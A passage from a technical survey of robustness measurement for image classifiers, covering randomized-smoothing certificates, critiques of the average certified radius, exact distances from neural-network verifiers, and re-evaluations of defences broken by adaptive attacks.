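The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. In an earlier example, classifier B had a flat boundary at distance 2 and a thin needle of misclassified inputs that came within 0.5 of the input. With $\sigma = 1$, almost no noisy copies land in the needle, so about 97.7% of copies keep their class and the certified radius is close to 2. This radius is correct for the smoothed classifier, because the few copies in the needle can't change the majority vote. But without smoothing, a change of size 0.5 can make B misclassify the input.

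Random noise is a poor guide to a network's own adversarial distance, but it can support a certificate here because the vote depends on how often the network predicts each class under noise, not on the distance to the nearest mistake. Sampling can estimate those frequencies.

The certificate can also be false, because an unusually favourable sample of noise can make $p$ look too high. The error probability of 0.001 applies to each input separately, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Dividing $\alpha$ by 10,000 would give 99.9% confidence that every certificate holds, but it would lower the largest radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ from 1.91 to 1.80.

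### Certifying with fewer samples

The simplest way to save computation is to use fewer samples and accept a smaller certified radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured this loss on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius was 0.501 with 10,000 samples, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100, so the hundredfold saving in the title reduced the radius by nearly half. On ImageNet, going from 10,000 samples to 1,000 lowered the average radius by 18% to 30%, depending on $\sigma$.

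Stopping early can save more samples when testing only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. If $p$ is far from the required value, a few hundred samples may be enough. But repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound increases the chance of an error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at all sample sizes at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

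One of his methods updates the bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and gives successive updates error probabilities of $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$ and so on, which add up to $\alpha$. Another treats each possible value of $p$ as the odds in a betting game. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. The method therefore rules out a value once the gambler's total reaches $1/\alpha$.

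On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an input was robust at a radius of 0.5, and 2,130 at a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623, and standard practice is to use 100,000. The betting method reduces the samples needed to measure certified accuracy at a fixed radius, but finding the largest radius for each input still takes many samples.

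Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is unnecessarily cautious when $p$ is close to 1. His version uses a random number between 0 and 1 to make the error probability exactly $\alpha$. The gain is typically small. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 samples that all agree, a random number of 0.5 raises the radius from 1.906 to 1.919.

Another approach is to train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) reports that for about a fifth of test images, such a network predicted a larger radius than sampling gave, so its predictions are not certificates. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction. It compares the predicted vote shares with sampled lower bounds on separate images and chooses an amount to subtract from all later predictions. If the network predicts 0.97 and the correction is 0.04, the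 certificate uses 0.93.

The method replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier with one run of the second network. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified and certified 70.3% of images at some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for sampling, and the gap was at most 0.84 percentage points on all four datasets. However, the main comparison allowed both methods an error probability of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the images used for the correction. An attacker who chooses the input can violate this assumption, whereas the guarantee from sampling holds for any input. Preparing the second network also takes computation, so the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, or about 200,000 compared with adaptive sampling.

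### Turning certificates back into one score

The average certified radius of a smoothed classifier is its mean certified radius over a test set, with misclassified and uncertified inputs counted as 0. By the area identity, it equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the average certified radius. They reviewed 13 smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024. Seven claimed the best results based on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

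Their first argument concerns a classifier that always gives the same answer. If this answer is the most common of $K$ classes, it is correct for at least a share $1/K$ of the inputs. Every noisy copy gets the same class, so the average certified radius is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

This score grows without limit as the number of samples increases, even though the classifier has learned nothing, but the growth is extremely slow. For ten equally common classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 samples, the constant classifier scores only 0.19. It would need more than $10^{29}$ samples to match the 0.562 that Sun and colleagues report for an ordinary smoothed network on CIFAR-10. In practice, nobody will mistake a constant classifier for a good one when there are many classes.

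With two equally common classes, the problem is more realistic. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one for which 90% of noisy copies get the right class on every input, using $\sigma = 1$:

| Samples | Constant classifier | 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples grows. Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier always scores higher. It scores about 1.91 with 100,000 samples, while the other classifier can't exceed 1.28 on average with any number of samples.

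The second argument is that easy inputs dominate the score. A small increase in $p$ raises the radius by about $2.5\sigma$ times that increase when $p$ is one half, and by more than $1{,}000\sigma$ times that increase near the largest certifiable radius. With 100,000 samples, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Inputs with $p$ below one half contribute nothing, so a small improvement on them has no effect.

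But as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a large effect on the score doesn't mean the improvement is easy to achieve. The imbalance also depends on measuring progress by $p$. If progress is measured by radius instead, an increase of 0.1 adds the same amount to the score for any input.

### Raising the average by neglecting hard inputs

Sun and colleagues then tried to raise the average by deliberately favouring easy inputs. They started from Gaussian training, which is ordinary training on noisy images, and made three changes. Partway through training, they discarded images on which the network did badly under noise. Of the remaining images, they showed the network those with a larger estimated radius more often. Finally, they used an attack to turn random noise into noise of the same length that was more likely to cause a mistake.

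The results below are for CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$. CAT-RS is the earlier training method with the highest average radius.

| Training | Average certified radius | Certified at any radius | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

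Their method raised the average by 35% over Gaussian training, but the share of images it could classify correctly and certify at all fell by more than nine percentage points. With $\sigma = 1$, they discarded 42% of the training images and reached an average of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a version that didn't change how often images appear achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

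The claim to beat CAT-RS is weaker at low noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the main result was 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the mean of three repeated runs was 0.561. The main point still holds because it requires only that a method designed to favour easy inputs can match the best scores.

A higher average doesn't always come at the expense of hard inputs, and the average alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. When the changes were tested separately with $\sigma = 0.5$, discarding hard images and showing easy ones more often raised the average to 0.672 and still left 68.5% of images certified, almost the same share as with Gaussian training. Adding the attacked noise caused most of the drop in that share. With $\sigma = 1$, however, the first two changes alone reduced the share from 51.5% to 48.8%.

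Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If every study uses the same number of samples and the same $\alpha$, researchers can report the highest certified accuracy that any $\sigma$ achieves at each radius. If the number of samples varies, they can report the distribution of $p$ across the test set, estimated with many samples. One model is then better than another only if, for every value from one half to 1, it has more inputs with $p$ above that value.

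The distribution also lets a reader calculate results for other settings without running the network again. With $\sigma = 1$, 100 samples and $\alpha = 0.01$, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a $p$ of about 0.81. In the model from Sun and colleagues, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images have a $p$ at least this high, so that is the expected certified accuracy. However, the same $p$ gives different radii for different $\sigma$, so the distributions are directly comparable only at the same noise level.

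These replacements often can't rank one of two models above the other. With $\sigma = 0.5$, for instance, Gaussian training is better at small radii and CAT-RS is better at large ones. Sun and colleagues accept this. They also say the field has made real progress, because the newer methods certify more inputs at large radii.

### What carries over to the mean adversarial distance

The constant-classifier problem is worse for the mean adversarial distance. No change can make a constant classifier wrong on an input it gets right, so the distance for that input and the mean are both infinite, regardless of the number of samples. An attack experiment would not reveal this, because the attack would fail on every correctly classified input. The reported score would then depend on how the researcher handles failures; in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, it would be 0. Reporting accuracy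 next to the mean exposes a constant classifier under either score.

The mean adversarial distance avoids the steep conversion from $p$ to a radius, because attacks measure distances directly. But large distances on easy inputs can still make up for small ones on hard inputs, as with classifiers A and B in the section on scores. This can affect the mean adversarial distance more than the average certified radius, because the mean adversarial distance has no limit on each input's contribution, while the average certified radius limits it to about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 samples.

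Sun and colleagues tested only smoothed classifiers, so their experiments don't show that training for a larger mean adversarial distance harms hard inputs. The adversarially trained networks that McCoppin and colleagues compared show a similar trade-off between small and large changes, which is some indirect evidence for this effect.

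## Studies that apply attacks and proofs to the same classifiers

Running attacks and proofs on the same inputs gives an interval for the mean adversarial distance. A narrow interval shows that the attack came close to the true distance. If the interval is wide, the attack may be weak or the proof may be loose, and we can't tell which from the width alone.

### Early measurements of exact distances

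*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used the verifier Reluplex to check how close Carlini and Wagner's attack comes to the true distance to misclassification. Verifiers could then handle only a few hundred units, so the test used a small MNIST network with 24 units per layer and 97% accuracy. It also used a second network of the same design that had been adversarially trained.

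For each of ten test images, the attack looked for the smallest change that produced each of the nine wrong classes. This gave 90 upper bounds per network and norm. Reluplex then narrowed each one by binary search until the largest size it had proved safe and the smallest successful change were within 0.001 of each other. Many searches ran out of time, under a limit that Carlini and colleagues don't state. For the searches that finished, the mean distances were:

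| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack | Exact | Average reduction per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Under $\ell_\infty$, the attack's mean was therefore about 10% too high on the finished searches for both networks. Six searches are too few to say much about the ordinary network under $\ell_1$. However, on the ordinary network, the attack's mean $\ell_\infty$ distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished on inputs close to a misclassification. The attack's error on the unfinished searches is unknown.

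The error also varied a lot. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled on a more distant misclassified point. Random starting points didn't help much. When the attack greatly overestimated the distance for one wrong class, it often did the same for the others on the same image. $r(x)$ is the smallest of the nine distances, but taking the smallest of the attack's nine results removes little of an error that they all share.

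The same experiment measured the effect of adversarial training. On the 35 $\ell_\infty$ searches that finished for both networks, the mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overstated both means but showed nearly the same improvement, so the training had moved the decision boundary and not merely made the attack fail. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the exact distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

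Tjeng and colleagues (2019) introduced MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming that can compute a distance directly. Instead of asking whether a mistake exists within a chosen $\epsilon$, the solver treats the size of the change as the quantity to minimise and requires the prediction to change. For the two-ReLU network in the section on formal proof, at the input (1, 0), the problem is

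$$\min t \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a-1| \le t,\; |b| \le t,\; s(a,b) \le 0$$

The answer is 0.25, the exact distance found earlier. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tjeng and colleagues found a significant gap between the exact distance and the certified lower bound in every case they examined. Strong and colleagues later adapted another verifier, Marabou, to minimise the distance directly, and it solves more cases than MIPVerify on some benchmarks.

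These early results come from small networks and the software of the time. They show that a good attack can estimate the distance to misclassification accurately on average but still be far off on particular images.

### Exact distances for twelve digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues measured far more distances. They used 12 MNIST networks common in verification research, all fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those it classified correctly. This left 2,301 network-image pairs, 1,147 with training images and 1,154 with test images.

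They used the $\ell_\infty$ norm and a complete branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of one hour of processor time per query. They searched 200 perturbation sizes, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proved robustness at 0.003 and found a counterexample at 0.005, they recorded 0.003.

An ordinary binary search can waste an hour on one query that never finishes. Queries close to the true distance are especially hard, and a binary search keeps moving towards them. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran several queries at once. Suppose two queries are running, at sizes 0.13 and 0.27:

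- A proof at 0.27 also covers 0.13, so the search cancels the smaller query.
- A counterexample at 0.13 is also a counterexample at 0.27, so the search cancels the larger query.
- A proof at 0.13 says nothing about 0.27. The larger query continues, and the search starts a new one at the midpoint of the range that remains.

On the training images, they compared different numbers of simultaneous queries:

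| Queries at once | Average number of queries | Processor time per image | Waiting time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

All five settings for the number of queries run at once found the same distances. Running more queries at once left less memory for each, which limited the benefit. Bosman and colleagues chose to run two at once, which cut the waiting time by 31% but used 25% more processor time than running one at a time. At 3.5 hours per image, measuring all 10,000 MNIST test images for a single network would take about four years of processor time.

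The search determined the distance to within 0.002 for all but 61 of the 2,301 pairs. For those 61, at least one query between the largest proved size and the smallest counterexample ran out of time or memory, or failed with another error. These failures were more common on relu_4_1024, a wide network, where they affected 19% of the test images, or about 18 of the 61 cases.

### What the exact distances show

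These distances can show whether the choice of $\epsilon$ can change a ranking of classifiers, without the errors that weak attacks or loose proofs introduce. On the training images, relu_4_1024 had a robust accuracy of 93% at $\epsilon = 0.012$, and another network, "net", had 100%. At $\epsilon = 0.04$, relu_4_1024 had 66% and net had 49%. (These percentages leave out misclassified images.) The true ranking of the two networks therefore depends on $\epsilon$, as it does for classifiers A and B in the section on scores, and a better attack or verifier would not settle which is more robust.

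Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the distances follow a log-normal distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, did not reject the log-normal for 11 of the 12 networks. The robustness margin's shorter confidence intervals rely on this result. With about 100 images, a failure to reject is only moderate support for the distribution, and the pattern seems to depend on the kind of network. When they retrained two of the designs adversarially, the test rejected the log-normal in seven of eight comparisons. Using the shorter intervals on an adversarially trained network therefore requires checking the distribution first.

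Distances on training images and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to push the boundary farther from training images than from test images, and robustness could be measured on the training set instead of unseen data. However, with about 100 images in each group, the test detects a difference only if the two cumulative curves are at least about 20 percentage points apart somewhere.

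Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the same images are easy to attack on different networks. For each pair of networks, they computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both networks put the images in the same order of distance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images, ranging from 0.18 to 0.82, and 0.39 on test images. For one pair, it was 0.74 on training images but 0.27 on test images.

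An image's distance to misclassification therefore depends on both the image and the network. Comparing two classifiers on the same images removes some of the variation between samples, but distances measured on one network are a poor substitute for measurements on another.

### Where exact measurement breaks down

Bosman and colleagues then repeated the search on harder cases: adversarially trained networks, convolutional networks, CIFAR-10, and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. For most of these, they ran α,β-CROWN on graphics processors and limited each query to one hour of real time. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they searched in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004.

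The table gives results on test images for four of the designs. "Open near the boundary" is the share of images with an unanswered query between the largest proved size and the smallest counterexample. "Nothing settled" is the share for which no query produced an answer. The gap is the average width of the interval, in $\ell_\infty$.

| Network | Training | Open near the boundary | Nothing settled | Average gap |
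|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| | PGD | 35% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| | PGD | 98% | 0% | 0.037 |
| | DiffAI | 73% | 0% | 0.006 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the average gap is almost 12/255, which is larger than the perturbation size of 8/255 at which researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks. The true gap is probably larger still, because the average leaves out the 47% of images for which the verifier reached no conclusion. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks and the convolutional GTSRB networks from the rest of their analysis.

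The upper end of each interval is the smallest perturbation size at which the verifier found a counterexample. The study didn't run separate minimum-norm attacks. A strong attack could have lowered the upper ends with little computation, but it couldn't have raised the lower ends, which were often 0 for the convolutional GTSRB networks.

The DiffAI row shows how much the gap's width depends on training. The DiffAI network has the same design as the PGD network above it, but its average gap is about a sixth as wide. Like the certified training methods described earlier, DiffAI includes an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs in the training loss.

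Wide gaps can also hide real differences between networks. For most of the adversarially trained convolutional MNIST networks, the distances Bosman and colleagues could prove were not significantly larger than with ordinary training. They suspect that tighter results might have shown an improvement.

These results conflict with Carlini and colleagues' on one point. In the later study, adversarial training increased the number of timed-out queries about 60-fold on one fully connected MNIST design. In Carlini and colleagues' study, Reluplex finished more than twice as many searches on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one. They had expected the opposite, since larger distances should mean longer searches. They checked whether fewer ReLUs changed state between each image and its adversarial version, found no significant difference, and left the result unexplained. The two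 studies used different verifiers, networks and search procedures, so it isn't clear which of these caused the disagreement. The later study covers many more networks, and its result agrees with the general experience that adversarially trained networks are hard to verify.

### Attacks paired with an estimated lower bound

Siedel and colleagues used CLEVER scores as the lower end of the interval and their attack distances as the upper end, which avoided the computation needed for verification. They tested 500 CIFAR-10 images on networks of similar size. One network had ordinary training, and another was also trained on randomly altered images, including images with random noise. A third, tested only under $\ell_2$, had adversarial training.

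| Training | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Images where CLEVER exceeds the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\ell_1$ | 3.66 | 0.18 | not reported |
| Ordinary | $\ell_2$ | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Ordinary | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random alterations | $\ell_1$ | 7.67 | 2.25 | not reported |
| Random alterations | $\ell_2$ | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
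| Random alterations | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Adversarial | $\ell_2$ | 1.78 | 0.40 | 14% |

The width of the interval varies widely. For the ordinary network, the attack distance is 20 times the CLEVER score under $\ell_1$ but only 1.2 times under $\ell_\infty$. For the network trained on random alterations, the mean CLEVER score under $\ell_\infty$, which is intended as a lower bound, is larger than the mean size of successful attacks. The size of a successful attack is a valid upper bound, so many of the CLEVER scores must be too high.

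A narrow interval therefore doesn't show accuracy when its lower end is only an estimate. Using 25 samples per image instead of 512,000 narrowed the interval by raising the ordinary network's mean $\ell_2$ score from 0.090 to 0.117, closer to the attack distance of 0.146. But the share of images with an impossible score also rose, from 15% to 37%. Scoring the 500 images took 18.5 hours with 512,000 samples per image and about 15 minutes with 25.

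Siedel and colleagues think CLEVER did badly on the second network because that network was trained on random noise. Such training makes a network's scores change slowly in random directions, which are the only directions CLEVER samples.

The upper bounds from attacks are useful even without a lower bound. The mean attack distances of the ordinary network and the one trained on random alterations differ by a factor of two. A PGD attack of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255, or 0.031, shows almost none of this difference because both means are well below that size. Under that attack, the ordinary network kept 0% of its accuracy and the other kept 1.4%.

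### The best attacked and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Public rankings usually report accuracy at a fixed $\epsilon$ instead of distances. For $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images, the leading networks on RobustBench had passed 70% accuracy under AutoAttack by 2024. Certified accuracy is far lower. The highest in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, for SortNet, a special design with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best ReLU network, trained with their own method AD-CERT, reaches 35.84%, and five other training methods for ReLU networks give between 35.2% and 35.6%.

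The two rankings cover different networks, so it would be wrong to attribute this difference of about 30 percentage points to loose proofs. The leading RobustBench networks are very large and are trained on extra, artificially generated images. The ReLU networks in the certified comparison have seven layers and are trained in ways that make them easier to verify.

Melis and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, because AD-CERT's teacher and student networks have the same design. The difference between the teacher's attacked accuracy and the student's certified accuracy splits into two parts:

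$$A_{\text{teacher}} - C_{\text{student}} = (A_{\text{teacher}} - A_{\text{student}}) + (A_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{student}})$$

Here $A$ is accuracy under AutoAttack and $C$ is certified accuracy. The first bracket compares two models under the same attack. The second compares an attack and a proof on the same model, so it counts the images for which the attack caused no misclassification and the proof gave no guarantee.

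| Dataset and $\epsilon$ | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified | Between models | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | −0.81 | 0.66 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, most of the difference comes from the models themselves. The student's robust accuracy must be between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 2/255, images that were neither successfully attacked nor proven robust make up almost half of the difference. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, they make up more than half.

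The student also loses accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for its certificates. At 8/255, it classifies 53.69% of them correctly, compared with 73.55% for the teacher.

The main problem for the teacher itself is that the bounds on its robust accuracy are loose. Melis and colleagues give its certified accuracy as approximately 0, because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are few, and a verifier that could certify 26% of all images would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 5% of the time. But even if the certified accuracy were 26%, the teacher's robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 26% and 41.99%.

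The proofs therefore don't show whether the teacher or the student is more robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The teacher does better under attack and is probably more robust. The student could be more robust only if AutoAttack overstated the teacher's robust accuracy by more than five points, but Scionis and colleagues found AutoAttack close to the best available attack for $\ell_\infty$ changes.

### Comparing verifiers on the same networks

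Running several verifiers on one network isolates the effect of the proof method, because the network's true distances stay the same. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) does this. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. Each benchmark consists of networks and properties to prove or refute.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The organisers run every tool on standard cloud hardware, with settings provided by the tools' authors, and compare how many problems each tool can handle and how fast. The competition therefore ranks verifiers, and its results are of little use for judging which classifiers are robust. α,β-CROWN won in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

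In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested complete verifiers on 38 CIFAR-10 and 41 MNIST networks, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No verifier was best on all problems. They found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks but often solved different problems, a difference that can't be seen from total scores.

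A network's certified accuracy depends on which verifier the researcher uses. Running several sound verifiers and keeping the largest certified radius for each image gives a lower bound at least as tight as any one of them gives alone.

König and colleagues also point out that competitors know the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them. Someone who runs the same tool with its default settings on a new network may get fewer proofs. AttackBench found a similar effect of default settings on attacks.

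### Whether attacks and proofs rank classifiers in the same order

Attacks and proofs rank classifiers in the same order when the proofs are exact or nearly so. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, the same network was more robust by both the attack's and the verifier's measurements, and by almost the same amount. On larger networks, the two rankings can be opposite.

Melis and colleagues compared three training methods that use the same teacher, network design and verifier. RSLAD-CERT is a variant of AD-CERT that also trains the student to match the teacher on unaltered images. CC-DIST makes the student copy the teacher's internal features. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by certified accuracy:

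| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 68.38% / 65.20% | 36.46% / 35.60% | 30.68% / 27.68% |
| RSLAD-CERT | 68.27% / 64.36% | 36.50% / 35.19% | 30.90% / 27.14% |
| CC-DIST | 69.97% / 59.80% | 35.69% / 34.55% | 32.66% / 23.57% |

On TinyImageNet, ranking the classifiers by accuracy under attack gives the reverse of ranking them by proven accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST ranks first under attack and last by proof. Its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.80% (the proven lower bound) to 69.97% (its accuracy under attack), a range that contains the whole range for AD-CERT. Either ranking could be correct. The attack ranking might be wrong if AutoAttack missed more mistakes on CC-DIST than on the other classifiers, and the proof ranking might be wrong if CC-DIST's network is harder to verify rather than less robust.

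A test for settling such cases follows from the two bounds. Classifier A has a higher robust accuracy than classifier B on a test set if

$$C_A > A_B$$

that is, if A's certified accuracy is higher than B's attacked accuracy. The same reasoning works for mean distances: A's mean certified radius must exceed B's mean attack distance on the same images.

No pair in the table passes this test. The closest pair is AD-CERT against CC-DIST at 8/255, where 35.60% is below 35.69% by nine images in 10,000.

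The MNIST networks at $\epsilon = 0.3$ do pass. The student's certified accuracy is 93.98%, while AutoAttack reduced the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%. The student is therefore more robust than its teacher on those test images, and no stronger attack or better verifier can change that. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher, but successful attacks on the teacher were enough for this comparison. The margin is only 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 of the 10,000 test images, so another sample of digits might give a different result.

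## Reported failures of scores and of certificates

Some robustness figures were false, as when CLEVER's estimated lower bounds exceeded the size of successful attacks. Others were correct but showed less than readers assumed. The average certified radius, for example, can rise while a classifier gets worse on hard inputs. Accuracy under attack also usually shows less than readers assume. If a stronger attack lowers it, the first attack missed some mistakes, but the first measurement may still be correct for the attack it used.

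### Attacks adapted to a defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-evaluated nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven masked their gradients. Athalye and colleagues adapted an attack to each of the seven and, under each defense's original threat model, broke six completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

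One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only in jumps, so it gives a gradient attack no usable gradient. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the developers' attack. When they instead computed gradients through a smooth version of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

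In the developers' own tests, images altered to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, which was further than an attack with full access to the defended network lowered it. This was a warning sign, because an attack with full access should do at least as well.

Another of the seven defenses resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images under their strongest attack, and they considered an attack over more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over the random choices at each step of their attack, a method called expectation over transformation.

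By 2020 nearly all developers were testing their defences with adapted attacks, but many of these attacks were still too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it tested, which came from three leading conferences. One, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs survive, so the score jumps and its gradient is useless. The paper's attack recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points near the image. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

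A second defence in the group tried to detect attacks by checking how an image's class scores changed under noise. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of them. It caught none after Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and made the result withstand noise.

Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for defences in general. They also concluded that nobody can automate adapted attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested this by having AI agents attack published defences. The agents cut one defence's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2% but failed to halve the accuracy of several others. They ran on language models from early 2025 or before, so newer agents may do better.

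*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, including JPEG compression, which Athalye and colleagues had already broken as a defence for photographs. With compression, robust accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. The test covered only 60 pages, and the interval around the 8.3% figure runs from 1.7% to 16.7%.

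### An attack that exceeded its own limit

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of this re-evaluation, by some of the same researchers, which wrongly reported accuracy near zero under $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255.

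In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025), one of the defence's developers, traced the error to the attack's repeated rounds. Each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's altered image instead of from the original. The total change reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The classifier did misclassify the altered images, but these results did not measure its accuracy at 8/255.

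The defence lost most of its claimed robustness even after the correction. Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding one improvement at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attacking a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

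On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Fort measured more than 20%, but that result was preliminary and came from a stronger version of the defence, so the two figures don't conflict.

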